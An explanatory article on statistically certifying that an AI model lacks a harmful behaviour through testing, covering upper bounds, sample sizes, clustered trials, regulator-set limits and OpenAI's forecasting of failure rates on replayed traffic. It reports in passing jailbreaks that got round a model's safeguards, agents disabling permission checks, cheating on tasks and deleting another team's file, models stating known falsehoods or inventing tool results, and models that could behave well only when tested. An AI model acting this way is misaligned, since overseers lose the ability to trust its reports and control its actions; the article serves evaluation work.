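# Certifying that an AI model lacks a specific harmful behaviour through behavioural testing

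## What it means to certify that a behaviour is absent

Behavioural testing means giving an AI model inputs and recording what it does. Developers, auditors and regulators use the records to support claims that a behaviour is absent, for example that a chatbot does not help people build weapons, or that a coding agent does not delete files without permission. A certificate lets others check such a claim by stating, at a given confidence level, that a named model version's failure rate is below a given threshold on a specified distribution of inputs, as judged by a specified grader. It covers only one behaviour, so a model with a sound certificate may still be dangerous in other ways.

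Suppose a company wants to put a chatbot on its customer-support pages. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly sampling the next fragment of a word, so the same message can get different replies. Some customers who write in are in distress, and the chatbot must not encourage self-harm. Before release, testers hold 3,000 conversations with it, each of which counts as one trial. A trial is a failure if the chatbot encourages self-harm in it. A grader, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, judges every trial and finds no failures.

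### Four claims from one clean result

The company might now say any of the following, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. The testers observed no failure in 3,000 conversations.
2. The chatbot passed the self-harm test suite.
3. Failures will be rare when customers use the chatbot.
4. The chatbot cannot encourage self-harm.

The count of failures records what happened in the test, and someone could dispute it only by disputing the grading. Whether the chatbot passes also depends on the pass mark somebody chose. If the rule requires 99% of conversations to be acceptable, a chatbot with 30 failures in 3,000 conversations still passes. Both the count and the pass describe only the tested conversations, so claiming that failures will be rare in future use requires an inference from that sample.

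Suppose the chatbot fails in one conversation per 1,000 and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations is then about 5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. At one in a million it is 99.7%, almost the same as the 100% for a chatbot that never fails. More trials make lower rates detectable, but some positive rate always remains compatible with a clean result, so finite testing can at most support the claim that failures are rare.

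Random sampling of replies further widens the gap between "rare" and "impossible". *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) distinguishes the one reply a tester saw from the total probability of harmful replies to the same prompt; a refusal reveals little about that probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches the tree of possible replies and proves a lower bound on this probability, even where the true value is extremely small. Any proven bound above zero disproves the claim that a harmful reply is impossible, although ordinary users might never see one.

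A single failure disproves the claim that a behaviour is absent, provided that testers can reproduce the failure and so rule out a grading error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much failures and clean results each change the odds that the model is capable of the harmful output. If a test procedure produces false findings with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies those odds by 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. A clean result leaves them roughly unchanged, however many trials were run.

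Tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, produced both kinds of evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's test results for the model, one outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The partner also tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a jailbreak that worked on single-message questions about offensive hacking within a few hours of getting access. Both tested the model with its launch safeguards. The partner's result was still accurate for the prompts it had tried.

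### The parts of a complete certificate

For the support chatbot, a complete certificate might read as follows:

> With 95% confidence, version 4 of the chatbot encourages self-harm in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations drawn from ordinary support traffic, when it runs with the system prompt and filters in force on 1 March. The attached rubric defines what counts as encouraging self-harm, and two clinicians read every transcript to judge whether it met that definition.

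The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. Removing any part of the sentence would change the claim.

The definition of the behaviour matters most in borderline cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes replies in which the model acknowledged that self-harm can regulate difficult emotions or bring relief. The replies consistently discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, yet Anthropic considers the statements undesirable in any context. Such replies pass a rubric that counts only urging self-harm but fail one that counts any validation of it, so the company's 3,000 clean transcripts could contain dozens of failures under the second rubric. There is no industry standard that would settle the definition. Partnership on AI (2026), an organisation that develops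 guidance across the industry, reports that companies have not agreed on what an appropriate response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm is.

A certificate that names only the model, and not the system around it, may describe a product nobody uses. In Anthropic's tests of whole conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of them (plus or minus 14 points) when testers used the API without a system prompt. The same underlying model responded appropriately in 94% (plus or minus 7) on claude.ai, the consumer product, with its system prompt. Inappropriate responses include much more than encouragement of self-harm, so these figures are weak evidence about the rate of the worst failures. The date of testing also matters. Anthropic notes in its June card that system prompts and filters change on a different schedule from models, and it calls its results for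 the product a snapshot. If the support company rewrites its prompt in April, the March certificate no longer covers the system in use.

A rate such as "fewer than one in 1,000" has no unit unless the certifier states what counts as a trial. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 99.30% of the time to single messages about self-harm that posed a potential risk, but it passed only 60% of whole conversations through the same interface. The two tests also use different rubrics, so neither result can substitute for the other. Kaur finds a subtler case in Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users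 would experience. In red-teaming, where people attack the model deliberately, an expert might send a hundred messages and shape each one in light of the last reply. Kaur counts all of them as one trial.

The meaning of a clean result also depends on where the trials come from. The test distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, from which testers draw trials; the target distribution is what the model will meet in use. Kaur points out that a clean result on the test distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate in the target distribution without an argument linking the two, since the inputs that cause failures could be rare in the tests and common in use. Suppose one support conversation in 200 involves a customer in distress. A random draw of 3,000 ordinary conversations would contain about 15 of these, whereas a suite written by clinicians might contain 3,000, yet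 "no failures in 3,000 conversations" could describe either result. The choice of inputs can also change a measured rate substantially. In earlier Anthropic work on user wellbeing, Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, responded appropriately in 56% of multi-turn scenarios, but in only 36% of cases where it had to continue a real conversation that had already become worrying.

A certificate should specify the grader, because failures that the grader misses are not counted. If the company used a keyword filter instead of clinicians, its clean result would mean only that no chatbot reply contained the listed words. As Kaur observes, a stricter grader raises the measured failure rate of the same model. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for outside researchers, therefore asks them to compare automated graders with human experts and publish how well the two agree.

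"Rare" also needs a number. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites the practice of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, which calls a failure "frequent" if its chance is above one in 1,000 per year and "incredible" if it is below one in 10 million per year. A chatbot's certificate gives a rate per conversation, so a reader has to multiply it by the number of conversations per year to get a yearly figure. With a million conversations a year, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 means almost 1,000 failures.

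Finally, a threshold without a confidence level is close to arbitrary, because the same 3,000 clean conversations support "below 0.08%" at 90% confidence, "below 0.10%" at 95% and "below 0.16%" at 99%.

Formal work on verification already specifies most of these parts. *BEAVER* (2025) introduces a program that computes bounds on a language model's outputs. It defines risk relative to a model, a grader (called an "oracle"), a distribution of prompts and a probability above which a prompt counts as risky. It then estimates the share of risky prompts from a random sample at a stated confidence. Public safety disclosures are much less complete. In a preliminary review of nine, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

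### How to read the numbers

The 0.10% in the chatbot's case is an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result at the chosen confidence level. The chatbot's actual failure rate could be far lower, or zero. When a test finds no failures, the bound at a given confidence level depends only on the number of trials, so small test sets give loose bounds. Anthropic's guide suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn evaluations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-message ones. Those sizes may work well for comparing models, but 100 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 3%.

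A 95% confidence level means that a chatbot whose failure rate is at or above the threshold will get a clean result at most about 5% of the time. Suppose an auditor tests 100 chatbots, each of which fails in one conversation per 1,000. About five of them will get through 3,000 conversations without a failure by luck, and the auditor will wrongly certify that those five fail less often than that. The confidence level is not the probability that a particular chatbot is below the threshold, because that also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. Nor is it the share of conversations that are safe. It accounts only for chance in the drawing of trials, so a lenient grader or an unrepresentative sample can make the certificate false at any confidence level.

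The calculation also assumes a held-out test set, meaning test inputs that were not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Suppose the company ran five candidate versions, each with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, through the 3,000 conversations and released one that produced no failures. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version would produce no failures is more than one in five, rather than the one in twenty implied by the "95% confidence" the company would still publish.

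An upper bound gives the highest rate at which a model might plausibly fail, whereas a forecast estimates the likely rate. The test of a forecast is its calibration, which is how closely the predicted rate matches the frequency later observed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applies this standard to undesired behaviours in chat models. Suppose the support company predicts two failures per 10,000 conversations. If it then finds about 20 in the first 100,000, its forecast was well calibrated. If it finds 100, the forecast was poorly calibrated, even though that rate is still within the upper bound of one in 1,000 set by the clean result.

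### What a model tends to do and what it can do

The failures discussed so far could happen when ordinary customers write to the chatbot. A tester could also try to cause one deliberately, by presenting the request as fiction, pressing the model over fifty messages or retraining it on harmful examples. These attempts test what the model can do when pushed, whereas ordinary conversations test what it tends to do. A chatbot could do well in ordinary conversations and badly under deliberate attempts. The tendency probably matters more for a customer in distress who isn't trying to defeat the safeguards.

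Developers make both kinds of absence claim. *Safety Cases* (2024), which classifies arguments that an AI system is safe, separates inability arguments from trustworthiness arguments. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, contains an example of each. The company judges that the model falls below a capability threshold for replacing rare expert talent in developing novel weapons. It also reports that the model worked around safety controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally.

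Inability is harder to certify than a lack of tendency, because a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind claims of inability. Testers must have considered the relevant routes to harm, chosen tasks that any dangerous model would be able to do, and drawn out the model's full ability. For misuse by outsiders, they suggest that the last assumption may be defensible if testers have more access than the public, including access to versions without safety training. They argue that if a developer cannot justify the assumptions, the results support no conclusion beyond the specific tests. That seems right for inability, but it is too strict for tendency, because a random sample of realistic conversations can support a modest claim about similar conversations even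 if no one has found the model's limits.

Researchers disagree about how much a clean record can establish, even when the certificate is complete. Kaur holds that a clean result supports a stated bound, and that evaluators should publish the bound and claim no more than it allows. OpenAI forecasts failure rates by running a new model on real traffic, then checks the forecasts after release. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) and *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argue that behaviour alone cannot verify that some things are absent, such as a hidden objective, because a model that behaves well only under test can leave the same record as one that behaves well everywhere.

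## The view that a clean result supports a stated bound

On this view, a safety test is a sample, and its size limits what anyone may claim from the result. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, makes the fullest case. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the same problem as a hypothesis test. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem want a public authority to set the threshold the test must meet.

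Kaur argues partly against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and draws a comparison with medicine, where small trials were once accepted as proof that a drug was safe. After thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims based on them. Developers could adopt the same discipline with little effort, since anyone who has run a test already has the two numbers that the simplest bound requires.

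### From a count to a bound

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent trials. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would make the clean result less likely. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in the medical journal JAMA in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

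AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on none of them has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one in 174. The support chatbot's 3,000 clean conversations give a bound of 0.10%. Testers can also use the formula to plan how many trials to run. A claim of "below 1%" requires 299 clean trials, "below 0.1%" requires 2,995 and "below 0.01%" requires 29,956, so a threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials.

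If some trials are failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to any count. It is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would have a 5% chance of occurring. Suppose two of the chatbot's 3,000 conversations are failures. The observed rate is 0.07%, but the bound is about 0.21%, so the company can no longer claim a rate below one in 1,000. With ten failures, the observed rate would be 0.33% and the bound about 0.56%.

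A rule that allows no failures often rejects models that meet the threshold. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 conversations fails at half the rate that a threshold of one in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. The company can allow for some failures by running a longer test. About 4,750 trials support the same threshold if one of them is a failure, and about 6,300 if two are.

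### How much a clean result should change a decision

Besides the upper bound, a regulator deciding on a release needs to know how strongly the test result supports the model being acceptable rather than unacceptable. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unacceptable divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

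In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, because developers often report halving a harm rate. The ratio for a clean result is then [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, where p is the unacceptable rate. With p at 0.1%, 520 trials give a ratio of 0.77, so a reader who began at even odds would still put the chance of an unacceptable model at 43%. The support chatbot's 3,000 trials give a ratio of 0.22, so the company can truthfully publish "below 0.1% at 95% confidence" while the same reader still sees an 18% chance that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%.

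How low the odds that the model is unacceptable must go depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable model is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, release becomes the better choice once the odds fall to 1/L. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a clean result that cuts the odds a hundredfold, which takes 9,204 trials when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. If earlier evidence had brought the odds down to 1 to 10, 4,602 trials would be enough. The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation, because they can't come from the test and a developer may well set them lower than a regulator does.

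Kaur's sample sizes for different claims, all of which assume a clean result and independent trials, are as follows:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate is below this rate, at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of this rate against half of it fall twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The same odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
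| The same odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A test that is too small for any row of the table still supports some upper bound. If a developer used AdvBench to test for a very rare behaviour, Kaur would want it to publish "at most one in 174" instead of "no harmful outputs observed".

The last three rows depend heavily on setting the acceptable rate at half of p. If the comparison were with a model that never fails, the ratio would be (1 − p)^n, and 2,995 clean trials would cut the odds that the model fails at a rate of 0.1% by a factor of twenty. Anyone who quotes such a figure should therefore say which two rates it compares.

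Kaur finds that, at a rate of 1% and with 520 trials, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer model here, so this does not mean that a clean record could outweigh a failure. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times, so even one failure is fewer than expected. One failure cuts the odds that the model has the 1% rate about sevenfold, and no failures cuts them about fourteenfold. When the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, a single failure does count against the model and multiplies the odds that it has that rate by 1.54.

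The same ratio applies to red-team campaigns if a whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a team's method would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to do the same at a rate of 0.1%. But if the method also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. Measuring a real team's success rate against unacceptable models requires a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour.

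### What existing test suites can support

A developer needs 299 clean trials to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but many more to show that it gives half as many harmful replies as the previous version. If the old rate is 1% and the new one 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model, about twelve times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison takes more trials because chance affects both counts and the two rates are close together.

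Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with both standards. The audit used the number of items in each suite and assumed failure rates, based on published estimates, to calculate what the suite could detect. It involved no new tests of models. The chance of detecting the drop from 1% to 0.5% was 14.9% with the 250 items of XSTest, 18.7% with the 400 of HarmBench, 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with the 2,100 of SafetyBench. None of the eight suites reached 80%. For a more common harm, with an assumed rate falling from 8% to 4%, four of them did.

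The suites are better at bounding a single failure rate. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 items needed for a threshold of 1%, but none has enough for 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 items. With 2,100 items, the chance is still 12%.

These percentages are only as accurate as the assumed failure rates, as Kaur acknowledges, but the broad pattern holds for any plausible choice. More seriously, two of the suites don't measure harmful replies. The 250 XSTest items are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, the largest suite in the audit, consists of multiple-choice questions, so it could not certify that a chatbot avoids a harmful behaviour, however many questions it had. Kaur also found that the prompts in two leading benchmarks differ from ordinary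 user messages, and more trials of the same kind would not fix this.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reach a similar conclusion about dangerous capabilities. They start by assuming that the model's rate is at or above a safety threshold, and conclude that it is lower only if the test result would be improbable under that assumption. When they applied the method to published data, several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

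### Stopping early and testing many behaviours

Testers often want to stop when the results look good, or to continue after a failure in the hope of lowering the observed failure rate. Doing either without a plan breaks the 5% guarantee. Suppose the support company plans to hold 3,000 conversations, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,750 conversations without seeing another. Passing a chatbot with no failures in 3,000 conversations, or with at most one in 4,750, would each be a sound rule for certifying a rate below 0.1% if the company had committed to it at the start. Using both gives a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% two chances to pass, which raises its probability of being wrongly certified from 5% to about 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

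A sequential test accounts in advance for testers checking the results repeatedly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, in which testers update a likelihood ratio after every trial. A clean trial lowers the ratio slightly, while a failure raises it sharply, doubling it if the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. The testers certify the model when the ratio falls to a lower limit, refuse when it reaches an upper limit, and otherwise run another trial. Both limits follow from error rates they choose before starting.

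When a capability is truly absent, this procedure gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. The reduction matters most when each trial takes a lot of time or compute, such as an agent run that lasts for hours. However, a few unlucky failures can make a sequential test longer than a fixed one.

Testing many behaviours creates a similar problem. Suppose a company tests a model for 20 behaviours at 95% confidence each, and the model's failure rate is right at the threshold for all of them. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this setting. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of behaviours, so each of the 20 must pass at 99.75% confidence. At a threshold of 0.1%, this only doubles the number of clean trials required for each behaviour, from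 2,995 to 5,989, and testers can often grade the same conversations for several behaviours. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength and gives each rank its own cut-off. It is less strict when several results are strong, but it depends on assumptions about how the tests are related.

A company needs no correction if it issues a single statement covering all 20 behaviours, and only when every test passes. If even one of the rates is too high, the test for that behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the company has at most a 5% chance of issuing the statement. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this logic to certify image classifiers against attackers who can choose among many attack settings. It searches for the setting with the weakest evidence of safety and certifies the classifier only if that setting passes.

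### When trials are not independent

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent, but in few test suites are they fully so. Designers usually write a limited number of scenarios and then paraphrase each one, sample several replies to one prompt, or run an agent through the same task many times. A model that handles one version of a scenario safely will probably handle the next version safely too, so later trials add less information than the first.

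Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the support company wrote 120 scenarios, made 25 paraphrases of each to reach its 3,000 conversations, and puts ρ at 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.34% instead of 0.10%. Kaur cautions that this last step is a rough guide, because the design effect describes the spread of an estimate, not the chance of a clean result. Kaur recommends models that represent the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which each scenario can have its own failure rate. With the same inputs,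 that model gives a bound of about 0.20%. Both bounds are above 0.1%, so the company can no longer claim a failure rate "below one in 1,000".

The company also cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no failures whose clustering it could measure. It has to use a value from a similar model that did fail, or assume a cautious one. In the worst case, all 25 paraphrases of a scenario always give the same result, so the test amounts to 120 trials and the bound rises to 2.5%.

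The Claude 2 results that Anthropic published in 2023 contain an early example of clustering, because the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. If each prompt counts as one trial, four failures in 328 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, by Kaur's calculation. Counting each response as a trial instead, the number of failures could be anywhere from 4 to 20. Anthropic noted that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, so someone who sent that prompt faced a far higher risk than the average over all prompts.

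In December 2026, the AI testing company Gray Swan launched a public test with the same structure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, compared with 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

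According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, the scenarios come from 11 environments and the testers repeat each variant five times. Repeating a variant shows how consistently an agent behaves in that situation, but reveals little about situations the test doesn't include. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

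The tracker clearly separates Astra from models that cheat in half their runs, but it could not certify that an agent almost never cheats at work. Suppose an agent never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks it will meet. The 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks in which it would cheat, given the same number of attempts, would still be 11%. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves, so even random sampling is a generous assumption.

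### A threshold fixed by a regulator

All these calculations require a threshold, which the developer usually chooses. Levy and Perl think a public authority should choose it instead. They examine the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and find that none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They take aviation as their example, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

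Levy and Perl propose two stages. In the first, the authority sets and publishes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. Engineers can't derive such a number from the system. In the second stage, testers without access to the system's internals calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the published limit. If the developer makes a material change to the system, testers calculate a new bound and compare it with the same limit.

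The separation would prevent a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. It would also let outsiders repeat the test and overturn a certificate. Feng and colleagues had already built their test for image classifiers around a preset limit on risk, partly with regulators in mind. Levy and Perl add a public decision about what the limit should be.

For the second stage they use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped develop. RoMA starts from an input that a neural network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA repeats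 this for many inputs of one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

The bell curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, which the rule of three cannot do. But testers must assume that the curve still fits far out in the tail, where they have no data. They must also assume that the altered copies represent the variation the system will encounter in use, and that nobody is attacking it. Because gRoMA starts from inputs that the network gets right, its result leaves out any pedestrian that the network misses in an unaltered image.

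Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system for cars. They borrow the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They describe the example as a proof of concept, and it includes no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

The method is far from certifying such a limit because it needs so many samples. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit requires. A limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion images, compared with about 4.6 billion clean trials under the zero-failure formula. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Even for a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, it requires about 1.5 million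 samples, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure formula. The units also differ, since the limit to be certified is a rate per hour and gRoMA estimates a rate per altered image.

Language models are even harder to certify, because their scores often fail the check for a bell curve when testers introduce random typing errors into a text. Levy and Perl accept that RoMA then gives no formal guarantee. They note that its estimates can still be accurate, and cite a case where it estimated a model's robustness at 94.44% and exhaustive counting gave 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is larger than the failure rate the support company wants to certify. Levy and Perl's main remedy is to narrow the range of inputs until the scores fit a bell curve again, and to state which inputs the certificate no longer covers.

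A regulator could keep the first stage without these tools. For the support chatbot, it could set a limit of one failure in 1,000 conversations and have testers compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires only independent, graded trials and does not assume a bell curve. Defining the range of inputs would be the difficult part. Levy and Perl define it as small variations on known inputs, but customers can write anything to a chatbot, so the regulator would have to specify the traffic that testers sample from.

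## The view that failure rates should be forecast on real traffic and checked after release

A regulator who sets a failure limit for a chatbot must also decide which conversations testers will sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI sample chats that users have already had with an earlier model. They replay these chats with an unreleased model and use the share of bad replies to forecast its failure rate. After release, they measure the rate in real use and compare it with the forecast.

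Williams and colleagues call their method Deployment Simulation. In their view, a test deserves trust to the extent that its predicted failure rates match the rates users later encounter. Kaur asks for an argument linking the test distribution to real use, whereas Williams and colleagues start with inputs from real use and then measure how much the remaining differences between the test and real use mattered.

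### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the support company has run version 3 of its chatbot for a year and wants to release version 4. It would take five steps:

1. Draw customers' messages at random from recent conversations with version 3, keeping each conversation up to that message and discarding everything after it.
2. Have version 4 write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
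3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add anything the audit finds to the list of tracked behaviours, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and record the share of replies that fail. These shares are the forecasts, and the company can use them when it decides whether to release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with version 4 and compare the results with the forecasts.

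In the last step, the company checks whether a new audit finds an important misbehaviour missing from the list, whether each known behaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual rates. Accuracy in the rates, or calibration, is the hardest to achieve, since forecasts with accurate rates would also get the direction of change right.

Each trial tests only one reply from version 4, because the customer's later messages were responses to version 3 and have to be discarded. Some of the sampled conversations will already be long and troubled, so the method covers late stages of a conversation. But version 3 wrote the earlier replies, so the method could miss a failure that version 4 would build up gradually over several turns of its own. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful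 improvement in their estimates.

### The GPT-5.4 study

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four deployments used "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts describe only this part of ChatGPT's use.

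GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern deception and similar conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

The researchers preregistered their work on GPT-5.4 by filing their predictions and statistical tests in a public registry before looking at the outcomes. They filed the first predictions on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic, filed new predictions on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The outcomes could not have influenced the April predictions, but those predictions came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

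They registered three hypotheses. The first was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. The second was that the forecasts would be more accurate than those based on Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

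**The first hypothesis failed.** The simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but on average it scored slightly worse than the unchanged rates (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as support). The table shows some of the rates Williams and colleagues published, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
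|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a falsehood the model's own reasoning recognises as one | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Help or praise for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

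The score for each category measures how improbable the forecast made the observed count. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N sampled replies, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. Common behaviours affect the average most. The simulation's forecast for stated falsehoods was so poor that it would have had the better average score without this category. Without its best forecast, the one for tool results, its average would have been far worse than that of the unchanged rates. Rates in many categories changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

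**The second hypothesis received qualified support.** Challenging Prompts cover only nine of the categories, and the simulation did better in six of them (p = 0.047). The researchers found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, which raised p from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore caution against calling the final result confirmatory. The original March predictions, the only ones that existed before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

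The third hypothesis is closest to a certificate. As predicted, an audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. By the rule of three, no occurrences in 700,000 trials would give an upper bound of 0.0004%. The researchers used a threshold of 0.003%, about seven times higher, because they relied on the audit to notice only behaviours that occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The result still depends on the audit catching every behaviour that occurs ten times or more.

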